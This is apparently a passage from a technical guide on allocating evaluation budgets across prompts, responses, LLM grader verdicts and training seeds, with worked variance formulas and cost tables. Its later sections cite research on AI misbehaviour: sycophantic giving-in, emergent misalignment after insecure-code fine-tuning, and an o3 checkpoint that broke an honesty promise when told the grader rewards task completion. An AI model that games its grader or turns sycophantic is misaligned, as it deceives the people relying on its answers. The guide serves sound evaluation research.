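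On MT-Bench, the questions differ from each other much more than a model's answers to the same question do, so adding questions is the best use of the budget. MindEval's scenarios share one rubric and differ mainly in the simulated patient, so adding a scenario helps less. If the remaining variation were all noise, running eight sessions per scenario would cut GPT-5.2's standard error from 0.074 to 0.032, and using eight times as many scenarios would cut it to 0.026.

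Responses can also vary more than prompts. In Miller's true/false test, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, the response variance (1/6) is twice the prompt variance (1/12). With $M$ answers per question, the variance of the score is $(1 + 2/M)/3$ times what it is with one answer. It falls by a third with two answers, by half with four and by five-ninths with six, but never by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions, with one answer to each, would halve it.

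### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If the fine-tuned model and the original answer the same prompts, the team can subtract one rating from the other prompt by prompt. A prompt that is hard for both models then largely cancels. If the prompt shifts of the two models have a correlation of $\rho$, and both models have the same standard deviations, the difference between their averages has variance

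$$\frac{1}{N}\left[2\sigma_P^2(1-\rho) + \frac{2\sigma_R^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma_G^2}{Mk}\right]$$

In Miller's example, with evenly spread scores, no response or grader noise and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12 before dividing by $N$. (Miller gives the paired figure as 1/9, a reduction of a third, but that is an arithmetic slip.) With the standard deviations from the opening example and a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors of the difference are:

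| Prompts × responses × verdicts | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 1 | 0.185 | 0.136 |
| 100 × 1 × 8 | 0.168 | 0.110 |
| 100 × 8 × 1 | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| 800 × 1 × 1 | 0.066 | 0.048 |

Pairing doesn't add to the grading budget, and it makes repetition more worthwhile because response and grader noise make up more of the remaining variance. Eight fresh responses reduce the standard error by 44% in the paired comparison and 20% in the unpaired one.

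Wang measured these effects on benchmarks with answer keys or automatic tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison between two models that each solve about half gives:

| | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
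| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In a paired comparison, the variation between a model's own answers to a question is usually larger than the variation between questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that the question error was about one-sixth of the sampling error. Averaging 36 answers per task would then reduce the total error to about a quarter of the sampling error with one answer per task.

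How much of the variance comes from answer sampling and how much from differences between questions depends on the temperature of the model under test. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, most of the variance came from answer sampling at $T = 0.8$ and from question differences at $T = 0.2$. The total variance stayed about the same, as Miller's argument against lowering the temperature would predict.

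Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one answer per question is that the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is one model's score. If the customer-service model gives in on 30% of 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the original model's rate would have to differ by more than 6 points, or about two standard errors, to be distinguishable from chance. Wang's data contain no grader noise, so the rule may not hold for language-model verdicts and would need to be checked on them first.

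### Why 800 verdicts are not 800 observations

A spreadsheet with 100 prompts and eight verdicts on each response has 800 rows. If the team treats the rows as independent, it gets a standard error of $\sqrt{1.72/800}$, or 0.046, when the correct value is 0.119. Its supposed 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 56% of the time. Adding more verdicts per response would narrow the reported interval but barely change the real error.

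The remedy is to average all the verdicts for each prompt first. If $\bar v_i$ is the average for prompt $i$ and $\bar v$ is the overall average, then

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

The spread of the prompt averages reflects all three kinds of variation, so the team does not need to estimate them separately. For a paired comparison, the same formula applies to the difference on each prompt.

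Prompts can be related too. If the team wrote ten versions of each of 20 factual disputes, its 200 prompts are closer to 20 independent observations than to 200, so it should treat each dispute as one cluster when calculating the standard error. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages.

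Even a correct standard error for the prompts leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of grader and wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, included those choices in tests of safety and political ideology and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this uncertainty. The larger standard error is appropriate for a claim about how any reasonable grader would score the model, but it is too cautious for a claim about one fixed set of graders.

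### Measuring the components in a pilot

To plan the main run, the team does need separate estimates. A pilot needs at least two responses per prompt and two verdicts per response, because with a single verdict there is no way to tell an unusual response from an unusual verdict. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same reason for repeating trials in any reliability study. From the pilot the team computes:

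- $S_G^2$, the average variance of the verdicts on one response;
- $S_R^2$, the average variance of the response means within one prompt;
- $S_P^2$, the variance of the prompt means.

Noise inflates the variances of the means, so the team has to subtract it:

$$\sigma_G^2 = S_G^2, \qquad \sigma_R^2 = S_R^2 - \frac{S_G^2}{k}, \qquad \sigma_P^2 = S_P^2 - \frac{S_R^2}{M}$$

With two responses per prompt and two verdicts per response, values of 0.36, 0.54 and 1.27 give variances of 0.36 for the grader, 0.36 for responses and 1 for prompts, as in the opening example. When a component is small, its estimate can be slightly negative, and the team can then plan as if the component were zero.

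Skipping the subtraction can make an effect appear where none exists. Feng and colleagues gave a grader several identical prompts and treated them as different, so the true variation between prompts was zero. With two calls per prompt and order, the uncorrected measure of prompt variation was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. Adding more items doesn't fix this. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, leaving out the correction still gave errors of about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

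Wang also warns against estimating noise by rerunning the whole test a few times and comparing the totals. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate computed question by question from the same data.

### Spreading calls over graders and wordings

A team that plans several verdicts per prompt can get them from different graders. Zhu and colleagues compared ways to use five grader calls on each MT-Bench question. Their round-robin method, CyclicJudge, collects five fresh responses and sends each to a different grader, so every grader's leniency or strictness counts equally. Having all five graders score the same response also balances the graders, but the result then depends on how good that one response happened to be.

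They drew 5,000 random subsets of the data and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the winner under the full data:

| Five grader calls per question | Wrong model on top |
|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51% |
| A random grader for each response | 33% |
| All five graders on one response | 27% |
| Round-robin | 20% |

The method defines the right winner as the five graders' joint favourite, so it doesn't count an error they share. It also assumes that the graders cost the same. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) argues that dividing the budget equally is usually wasteful when graders differ in price and in how noisy they are on each item.

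Messing found a similar pattern on 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the graders' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance, while repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean. Collecting one verdict from each combination of three wordings and three graders would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times the original number of calls.

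Repeating questions also wasted money on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Messing compared asking every question three times with asking new questions until they ran out, then using new wordings. For the same number of calls, repeating questions gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error. The test didn't involve a grader, but the same arithmetic applies to grading.

### What eight verdicts cost

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at the same two prices in September 2026. Suppose the grading prompt, including the conversation, is 2,000 tokens long, and each verdict, with a short explanation, is 150. The input then costs 0.4 cents and each verdict 0.15 cents.

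If the service can return eight completions from one call, the team pays for the input once. With eight separate calls, it pays for the input eight times unless the provider caches the prompt (stores the processed input for reuse). Caching doesn't store the answer, so each call still produces a new verdict. For Sonnet 5.5, writing the prompt to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later read costs 0.05 times the normal price.

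| Eight verdicts on one reply | Short explanations | With 3,000 reasoning tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One call, eight completions | 1.6 cents | 25.6 cents |
| Eight calls, cached prompt | 1.8 cents | 25.8 cents |
| Eight calls, no caching | 4.4 cents | 28.4 cents |

When the model writes short explanations, paying for the input once instead of once for each rating cuts the total cost by nearly two-thirds. This is also why eight ratings cost Lail and Markham only five times as much as one. When the model reasons at length, the saving is only 10%, because providers charge for reasoning as output.

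Spring (2025) lists minimum prompt lengths for caching of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the Claude models of the time, so a 2,000-token prompt could be cached on only some of them. A cached prompt also becomes available only after the first response has begun, so sending all eight calls at once means paying the full input price for each. A program can avoid this by sending one call, waiting for the reply to start and then sending the other seven.

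The choice of grader affects the cost much more than caching does. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost \$0.10 per million input tokens and \$0.50 per million output tokens, so 800 separate short verdicts cost about 22 cents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of \$10 and \$50, and reasoning settings from "low" to "max" with no option to turn reasoning off. At 3,000 reasoning tokens per verdict, 800 verdicts cost about \$142. The cheaper grader is worth using only if its bias is acceptable, which the team can check on its labelled replies.

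Grading is rarely urgent, so accepting slower processing is an easy way to save money. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests. For several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% on background requests with a two-hour window and 40% on those with an eight-hour window.

### Fitting the design to the prices

The opening comparison counted only verdicts, as though prompts and responses were free. Let $c_P$ be the cost of a new prompt, $c_R$ the cost of a new response including the grader's input tokens, and $c_G$ the cost of one more verdict on it. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

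$$k = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_R}\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_G}}, \qquad M = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_P}\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_R}}$$

with 1 as the minimum for each. Suppose the customer-service model's reply costs 0.2 cents to generate. Adding 0.4 cents for the grader's input gives $c_R = 0.6$ cents. With short verdicts at 0.15 cents each and equal response and grader noise, the best $k$ is 2. With long reasoning, a verdict costs over 3 cents and the best $k$ is 1. If the model under test were an agent whose every attempt cost \$1, five or six long-reasoning verdicts per attempt would be worth buying.

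The best number of responses per prompt depends on the price of prompts. If the team has thousands of suitable prompts on file, one response to each is best. If a specialist charges \$1 to write each prompt, the formula gives $M = 7.7$ responses per prompt. A hundred such prompts with eight responses each and two verdicts per response cost about \$107, and the standard error is 0.103. The same money would buy 106 prompts with one response and one verdict each, with a standard error of 0.127.

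### When every reply needs its own verdict

Grader noise that cancels in an average over many replies still affects each reply's rating. In the opening example, eight verdicts per reply instead of one lower the standard error of the metric by only 10%, but the error in each reply's rating by 65%, from 0.6 points to 0.21. Suppose the team keeps every reply with an above-average rating as training data, and that both the quality of the replies and the noise follow bell curves. With one verdict per reply, about 15% of the replies fall on the opposite side of the cutoff from the grader's expected rating. With eight, about 6% do.

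Giving every reply the same number of verdicts is still wasteful if the noise is concentrated in a few replies. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) sends each new call to the reply whose average is least certain. This is the reply with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts on reply $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of verdicts it already has. In the end, each reply receives calls in proportion to its variance, $\sigma_i^2$.

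Suppose repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on 80 steady replies and 1.2 on 20 borderline ones. With four calls per reply, 400 in total, the borderline averages have a standard error of 0.6. Making one call for each steady reply and 16 for each borderline one also takes 400 calls, but gives every reply a standard error of 0.3. Equal allocation would take 1,600 calls to bring the borderline replies down to 0.3.

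Nobody knows the noise levels beforehand. Saha and colleagues begin with a few calls on every reply, then divide the rest using a deliberately high estimate of each reply's variance, so that a reply whose first verdicts happened to agree is not neglected. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, they reached the same worst-case error with almost half the calls of the closest practical alternative. They treat the grader's expected rating as the true score, so the savings apply only to reducing error from noise.

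### Three verdicts, then nine

For yes/no verdicts, a simple rule does much the same job. The team takes three verdicts, stops if they are unanimous, and otherwise takes six more and uses the majority of all nine. If one verdict is correct with probability $q$, the first three disagree with probability $3q(1-q)$, so the expected number of calls is

$$3 + 18q(1-q)$$

which never exceeds 7.5.

| $q$ | Average calls | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of nine votes |
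|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.55 | 7.5 | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 10.6% | 9.9% |

If 80% of the replies have $q = 0.98$ and the rest have $q = 0.7$, the rule is right on 97.9% of them and uses an average of 4.0 calls per reply. Taking five votes on every reply would be right on 96.7%, and taking nine would be right on 98.0%. The team can make slightly fewer calls by stopping the second round as soon as either answer has five votes.

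If the service can return several completions per call, the rule saves a smaller share of money than of calls, because a second round means paying for the input again. At the prices for short explanations above, nine verdicts requested at once cost 1.75 cents per reply. The rule costs 1.1 cents on average, which is 39% less, and uses 55% fewer calls.

The rule cannot catch consistent errors. For a reply with $q = 0.1$, the first three verdicts are all wrong 73% of the time, and the rule makes no further calls.

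The rule also distorts the share of "yes" verdicts. If a reply has a 30% chance of "yes" on each call, the share under this rule averages 24%, because the team stops after three "no" verdicts but keeps going when the first three are mixed. To estimate the overall share, the team should use only the first three verdicts on every reply and keep the extra six for deciding individual cases.

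## When must the model under test be trained again?

The customer-service team grades only one trained model, no matter how it divides its grading budget. Suppose that model's average rating is 6.2. With more grading, the team can estimate the model's score more precisely. But the claim that fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts produces models that score 6.2 also covers models the team has not trained, and grading this one cannot show how they would have scored.

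Two training runs of the same recipe produce different models because the random seed sets the order of the transcripts and often the starting values of newly added weights. Each early difference changes the later updates. The resulting variation in scores is the training-run variance, and averaging it out requires more training runs.

The first claim is enough to decide whether to release this model, because customers will talk to this model, not to those another seed would have produced. The team needs the second claim if it plans to repeat the recipe every month or wants to warn other developers that such fine-tuning makes models sycophantic.

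### Runs and graded responses

Suppose the team trains $R$ models with different seeds and grades $m$ responses from each, one verdict per response. Each run shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_T$. Within a run, graded responses vary with standard deviation $\sigma_W$, which combines the response and grader noise of one fixed model. The average over all runs has variance

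$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Rm}$$

Grading more responses per run shrinks only the second term. (The formula treats the prompts as fixed. Otherwise the prompt term comes back, and more runs do not shrink it.)

If a run costs $c_T$ and a graded response costs $c_G$, the total cost is $R(c_T + m\,c_G)$. Multiplying the variance by the cost cancels $R$ and leaves

$$\left(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}\right)\left(c_T + m\,c_G\right)$$

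Only two terms of this product depend on $m$: $\sigma_T^2 c_G m$, which grows with it, and $\sigma_W^2 c_T/m$, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of graded responses per run is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_G}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_T^2}}$$

and the rest of the budget determines $R$. With \$200 per run, one cent per graded response, a run deviation of 0.1 points and a within-run deviation of 0.6, $m$ is about 850.

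| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 850 graded responses | \$208.50 | 0.102 |
| 1 run, 8,500 graded responses | \$285 | 0.100 |
| 2 runs, 850 each | \$417 | 0.072 |
| 3 runs, 850 each | \$625.50 | 0.059 |

Ten times as much grading barely changes the standard error, but a second training run cuts it by 29%. The second run costs more, but spending the same \$417 on a single run and about 21,700 graded responses would still leave a standard error of 0.100.

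The team needs only a rough idea of the two deviations, because halving or doubling $m$ from its best value raises the budget needed for a given precision by about 2%. If the run deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the best $m$ would fall to about 280.

When the team compares two recipes with one run each, the difference has a standard error of 0.144, so a gap of less than about 0.28 points could be luck. Using the same prompts for both does not help, because the shifts between runs do not come from the prompts. Comparing a recipe with the original model is easier, because the original is one fixed model and adds no run variance.

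### How much three runs can establish

The standard errors in the table assume that the team knows the run deviation. In practice it has to estimate it from the same few runs, which makes the interval much wider. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the run scores, the 95% interval for the method's mean is

$$\text{average} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's distribution and is 4.30 for three runs instead of the usual 1.96. If the observed deviation is 0.1, the results are:

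| Runs | Margin for the mean | 95% interval for the run deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.90 | 0.04 to 3.2 |
| 3 | ±0.25 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| 5 | ±0.12 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| 10 | ±0.07 | 0.07 to 0.18 |

After three runs, the team's 6.2 could be anything from 5.95 to 6.45. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, does not remove this uncertainty. With three runs, the usual 95% bootstrap interval spans the lowest to the highest score, because each of these extremes makes up the whole resample more than 2.5% of the time. If run scores are spread symmetrically, that interval contains the method's mean only 75% of the time. A bootstrap that resamples responses and ignores which run they came from does even worse.

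As with the pilot estimates, the team should subtract the noise, here $\sigma_W^2/m$, from $s^2$ to estimate the run variance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained 30 seeds of each of two reinforcement-learning architectures, calls the fraction of $s^2$ that is noise the noise share. In the team's example, the noise share is 4% with 850 graded responses per run, but 50% with 36. A team that graded only a few dozen responses per run could mistake grading noise for unstable training.

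### Retraining compared with regrading

Few studies have repeated both the grading and the training, but *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did. Their method gives more weight to the training examples that seem most useful. GPT-4o then compared each response from the resulting model with one from a model trained another way, and chose the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. The table gives the new method's win rates on questions from Yahoo Answers, with standard deviations. RHO-Loss and one-shot learning are other ways of weighting examples.

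| | Against standard training | Against RHO-Loss | Against one-shot learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LLaMA run, graded three times | 85.1% ± 0.3 | 54.0% ± 0.2 | 66.9% ± 0.5 |
| Three LLaMA runs | 82.9% ± 2.0 | 49.9% ± 0.4 | 62.6% ± 0.6 |
| Three Qwen runs | 81.7% ± 1.1 | 54.2% ± 0.2 | 63.8% ± 0.6 |

Judging by the deviations alone, retraining changed the scores much more than regrading did in the first column, and only slightly more in the others. But the averages also changed. The new method beat RHO-Loss 54 to 46 in one LLaMA run, with almost identical results across three gradings, but it had no lead on average over three runs.

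The original run's score of 54.0 is more than ten standard deviations from the three runs' mean of 49.9. No value in a set of three can lie more than 1.15 standard deviations from the set's mean, so the original run cannot have been one of those three. Either the three scores happened to be unusually close together, or something besides the seed had changed. Zhang and colleagues write that the repeated runs closely match the single-run results, which is true for Qwen but not for LLaMA.

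In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a larger spread. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before retraining one Qwen configuration with new seeds. A program, not a language model, scored the answers, and decoding was greedy.

| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form | Median reasoning length |
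|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 to 152 words for all three |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | |

The standard deviation across training runs is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points, apparently comparing that margin with the 7.7-point range. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across runs is about 2.5 times as large. Both ratios are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

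Two runs scored about 76 and one failed badly, so their mean is not close to any of the three scores. If a recipe fails one time in three, three runs will miss the failure about 30% of the time, and the team would need eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reporting every run's score is therefore more informative than reporting a mean and a deviation. The variation between runs also depends on the metric. All three models reasoned in Greek at similar length, but their accuracy and formatting varied widely.

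To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes at the 5% level, with a 90% chance of success, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for the number of runs per recipe:

$$R \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma_T}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

By this formula, detecting their 6.3-point effect takes 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes 40, which was more than they could do. The customer-service team, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, would need 6 runs per recipe to detect a difference of 0.2 points and 21 to detect 0.1. When the answer is small, the formula slightly underestimates the runs needed, because it assumes the standard deviation is known.

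*Sherpa* (2026) is a more typical case. It trains a language model to teach, then measures how accurately a student model answers questions. Runs with three training seeds averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and each run's 95% interval was about ±2.2 points. If that standard deviation is right, a claim about the method based on one run needs a margin of about ±3.9 points.

### Where retraining changed little

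In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a small Qwen model to imitate its own majority answers on 83 competition mathematics problems. Three training runs scored 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8%. One trained model, tested with three sampling seeds, scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 76.7%, while the untrained model varied by up to 1.5 points. On a test of only 30 problems, the deviation was 1.7 points between training runs and 0.7 to 1.2 between evaluations. A program checked the answers, so none of this variation came from a grader. The training lasted only about 13 weight updates, which may have limited the effect of the training seed.

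Retraining mattered even less in *StudentSim*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), which imitates individual students. Scores from three full retrainings of the chess version had a standard deviation of only 0.0009, on measures where the method scores 0.51 and 0.91. But each score is an average over 30 models, each specialised separately for one player and tested on thousands of positions. If the models vary independently, a single model's score could have a standard deviation of about 0.005.

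In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents about what a grader rewards, then tested whether the models' behaviour changed to match. With an earlier version of the recipe, they ran the same fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b five times, drawing new training documents each time. The five results spanned at most 6 percentage points partway through training and at most 4 at the end. If each test used about 300 samples, as in the main experiments, five identical models with a true rate near 50% would typically spread over about 7 points from sampling alone. The repeats therefore show no clear sign that results vary between training runs, though they could not have detected differences of a point or two.

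Run variance of a few points is too small to explain the study's main effects. For example, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty.

The clearest separation of the two sources comes from image generation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 networks with different seeds and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each. Retraining changed the standard quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images did. This ratio does not apply to language-model grading, because it depends on the size of each image set, just as the team's ratio depends on $m$. The paper's control experiment is more widely useful. With every random draw fixed and only rounding differences between hardware runs left, the deviation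 between networks fell from 0.438 to 0.047, so most of the spread came from the random draws.

### Emergent misalignment on one seed but not another

Seeds matter most when a study asks whether a harmful behaviour appears at all. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express harmful views on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the effect in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 720 completions from each trained model on a scale of 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

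Seven models never showed the effect. For the other five, the table gives the drop in the average rating relative to training on secure code:

| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

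A study with only the first seed would have found the effect in two models, and one with only the second would have found it in five. More grading would not have resolved this disagreement, because the grader already gave 94% of completions the same score when it rated them again, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98. The run deviation of this difference, estimated from the five pairs, is about 0.7 points.

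The labels "significant" and "not significant" exaggerate the disagreement, since Llama's 0.99 and Qwen's 1.02 are nearly equal but fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. All five effects were also larger with the second seed. This could be chance, which would move all five in the same direction 1 time in 16, or the seed may have put the training examples in an order that affected every model similarly.

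Timing may explain part of the spread. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment appears late in training, after the model has mostly learned to write insecure code. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 24 of about 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Two runs that stop at the same step can therefore differ in how far the misalignment has developed.

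A team doesn't have to repeat every condition equally often, and it makes sense to add runs for the conditions that decide a conclusion. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations, with three seeds per mixture. On some questions, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code rose. Because this was surprising, the researchers used six models instead of three for the mixtures with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. If the first three runs suggested the pattern, though, the new runs alone are a fairer test of it.

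### Several checkpoints from one run

Training programs usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they run. Grading the last few and averaging their scores requires no further training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal and Noise* on language models during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They measured how often small models' scores put two training datasets in the same order as larger models' scores did. Averaging the final checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised this agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% when the datasets were ranked by average score across 30 benchmarks. On most individual benchmarks, agreement changed by a percentage point or less.

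They also trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints were mostly the same ones whose scores varied more between runs, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoint scores can therefore be used to identify noisy benchmarks without training more models.

Averaging checkpoints does not remove the differences between runs. Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's late checkpoints before comparing the runs, so the seed variation they report remained after averaging. They state that averaging reduces only one of many sources of noise.

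For the customer-service team, suppose the run deviation of 0.1 combines a lasting shift with a deviation of 0.08 and a wobble between checkpoints of 0.06. Spreading the 850 graded responses over five checkpoints lowers the standard error from 0.102 to 0.087 if the wobbles are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their wobbles are unlikely to be fully independent and the real gain would be smaller. Adding more checkpoints could not lower the standard error below 0.08, while a second run brings it to 0.072.

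Averaging scores across checkpoints can also mislead if the behaviour is still changing. The final checkpoints of a short fine-tune might include some from before emergent misalignment appears and some from after, and their average would not describe the model at either stage. A team that plans to release the last checkpoint needs that checkpoint's own score.

### Claims from a single run

With one training run, the team can state how its model behaves. In the example, 850 graded responses give a 95% interval of 6.16 to 6.24 for this model on these prompts, not counting any grader bias. The interval for the training method would be wider, 6.0 to 6.4, even if the team knew that the standard deviation between runs was 0.1, which it can't estimate from one run.

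If one fine-tuned model clearly gives in to mistaken users more than the original did, that run also proves that fine-tuning on these transcripts can have this effect. It does not establish how often the effect occurs. A single run without the effect is weak evidence that the recipe is safe. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, for example, three models had mixed results.

A claim about the method is reasonable if the effect is far larger than any plausible variation between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares two ways of training agents for machine-learning work, with three seeds each. The new method led by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of tasks, and the standard method's three runs had a deviation of only 1.0, so comparing one run of each would almost certainly have given the same winner. On unfamiliar tasks, the new method led by only 5.0 points, although each of its runs still beat all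 three of the standard method's runs. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20. All six runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the measured deviation leaves out variance from the earlier training stage.

The run deviation has to be estimated from repeated training, either the team's own or that of a closely similar experiment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sensibly accepts one seed for measurements such as processing speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. For a trained behaviour, a small spread between prompts within one run does not show that the variance between seeds must be small, though the guide argues that it can. Every prompt in the run goes to the same model, so a shift that affects all of them equally does not change their spread.

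If the team trained several models, it should say how many and report them all. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs, the best of five runs scores on average about 0.12 points above the method's mean, enough to look like an improvement. *Memory or a Clock?* guards against reporting only the best runs by fixing the list of seeds in a written plan before the first run.

Teams that cannot train every recipe more than once can sometimes compare groups of runs instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained 15 models with various data and settings, some with a second training phase and some without. No single pair of models could have shown whether that phase mattered, but the two groups differed by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008).
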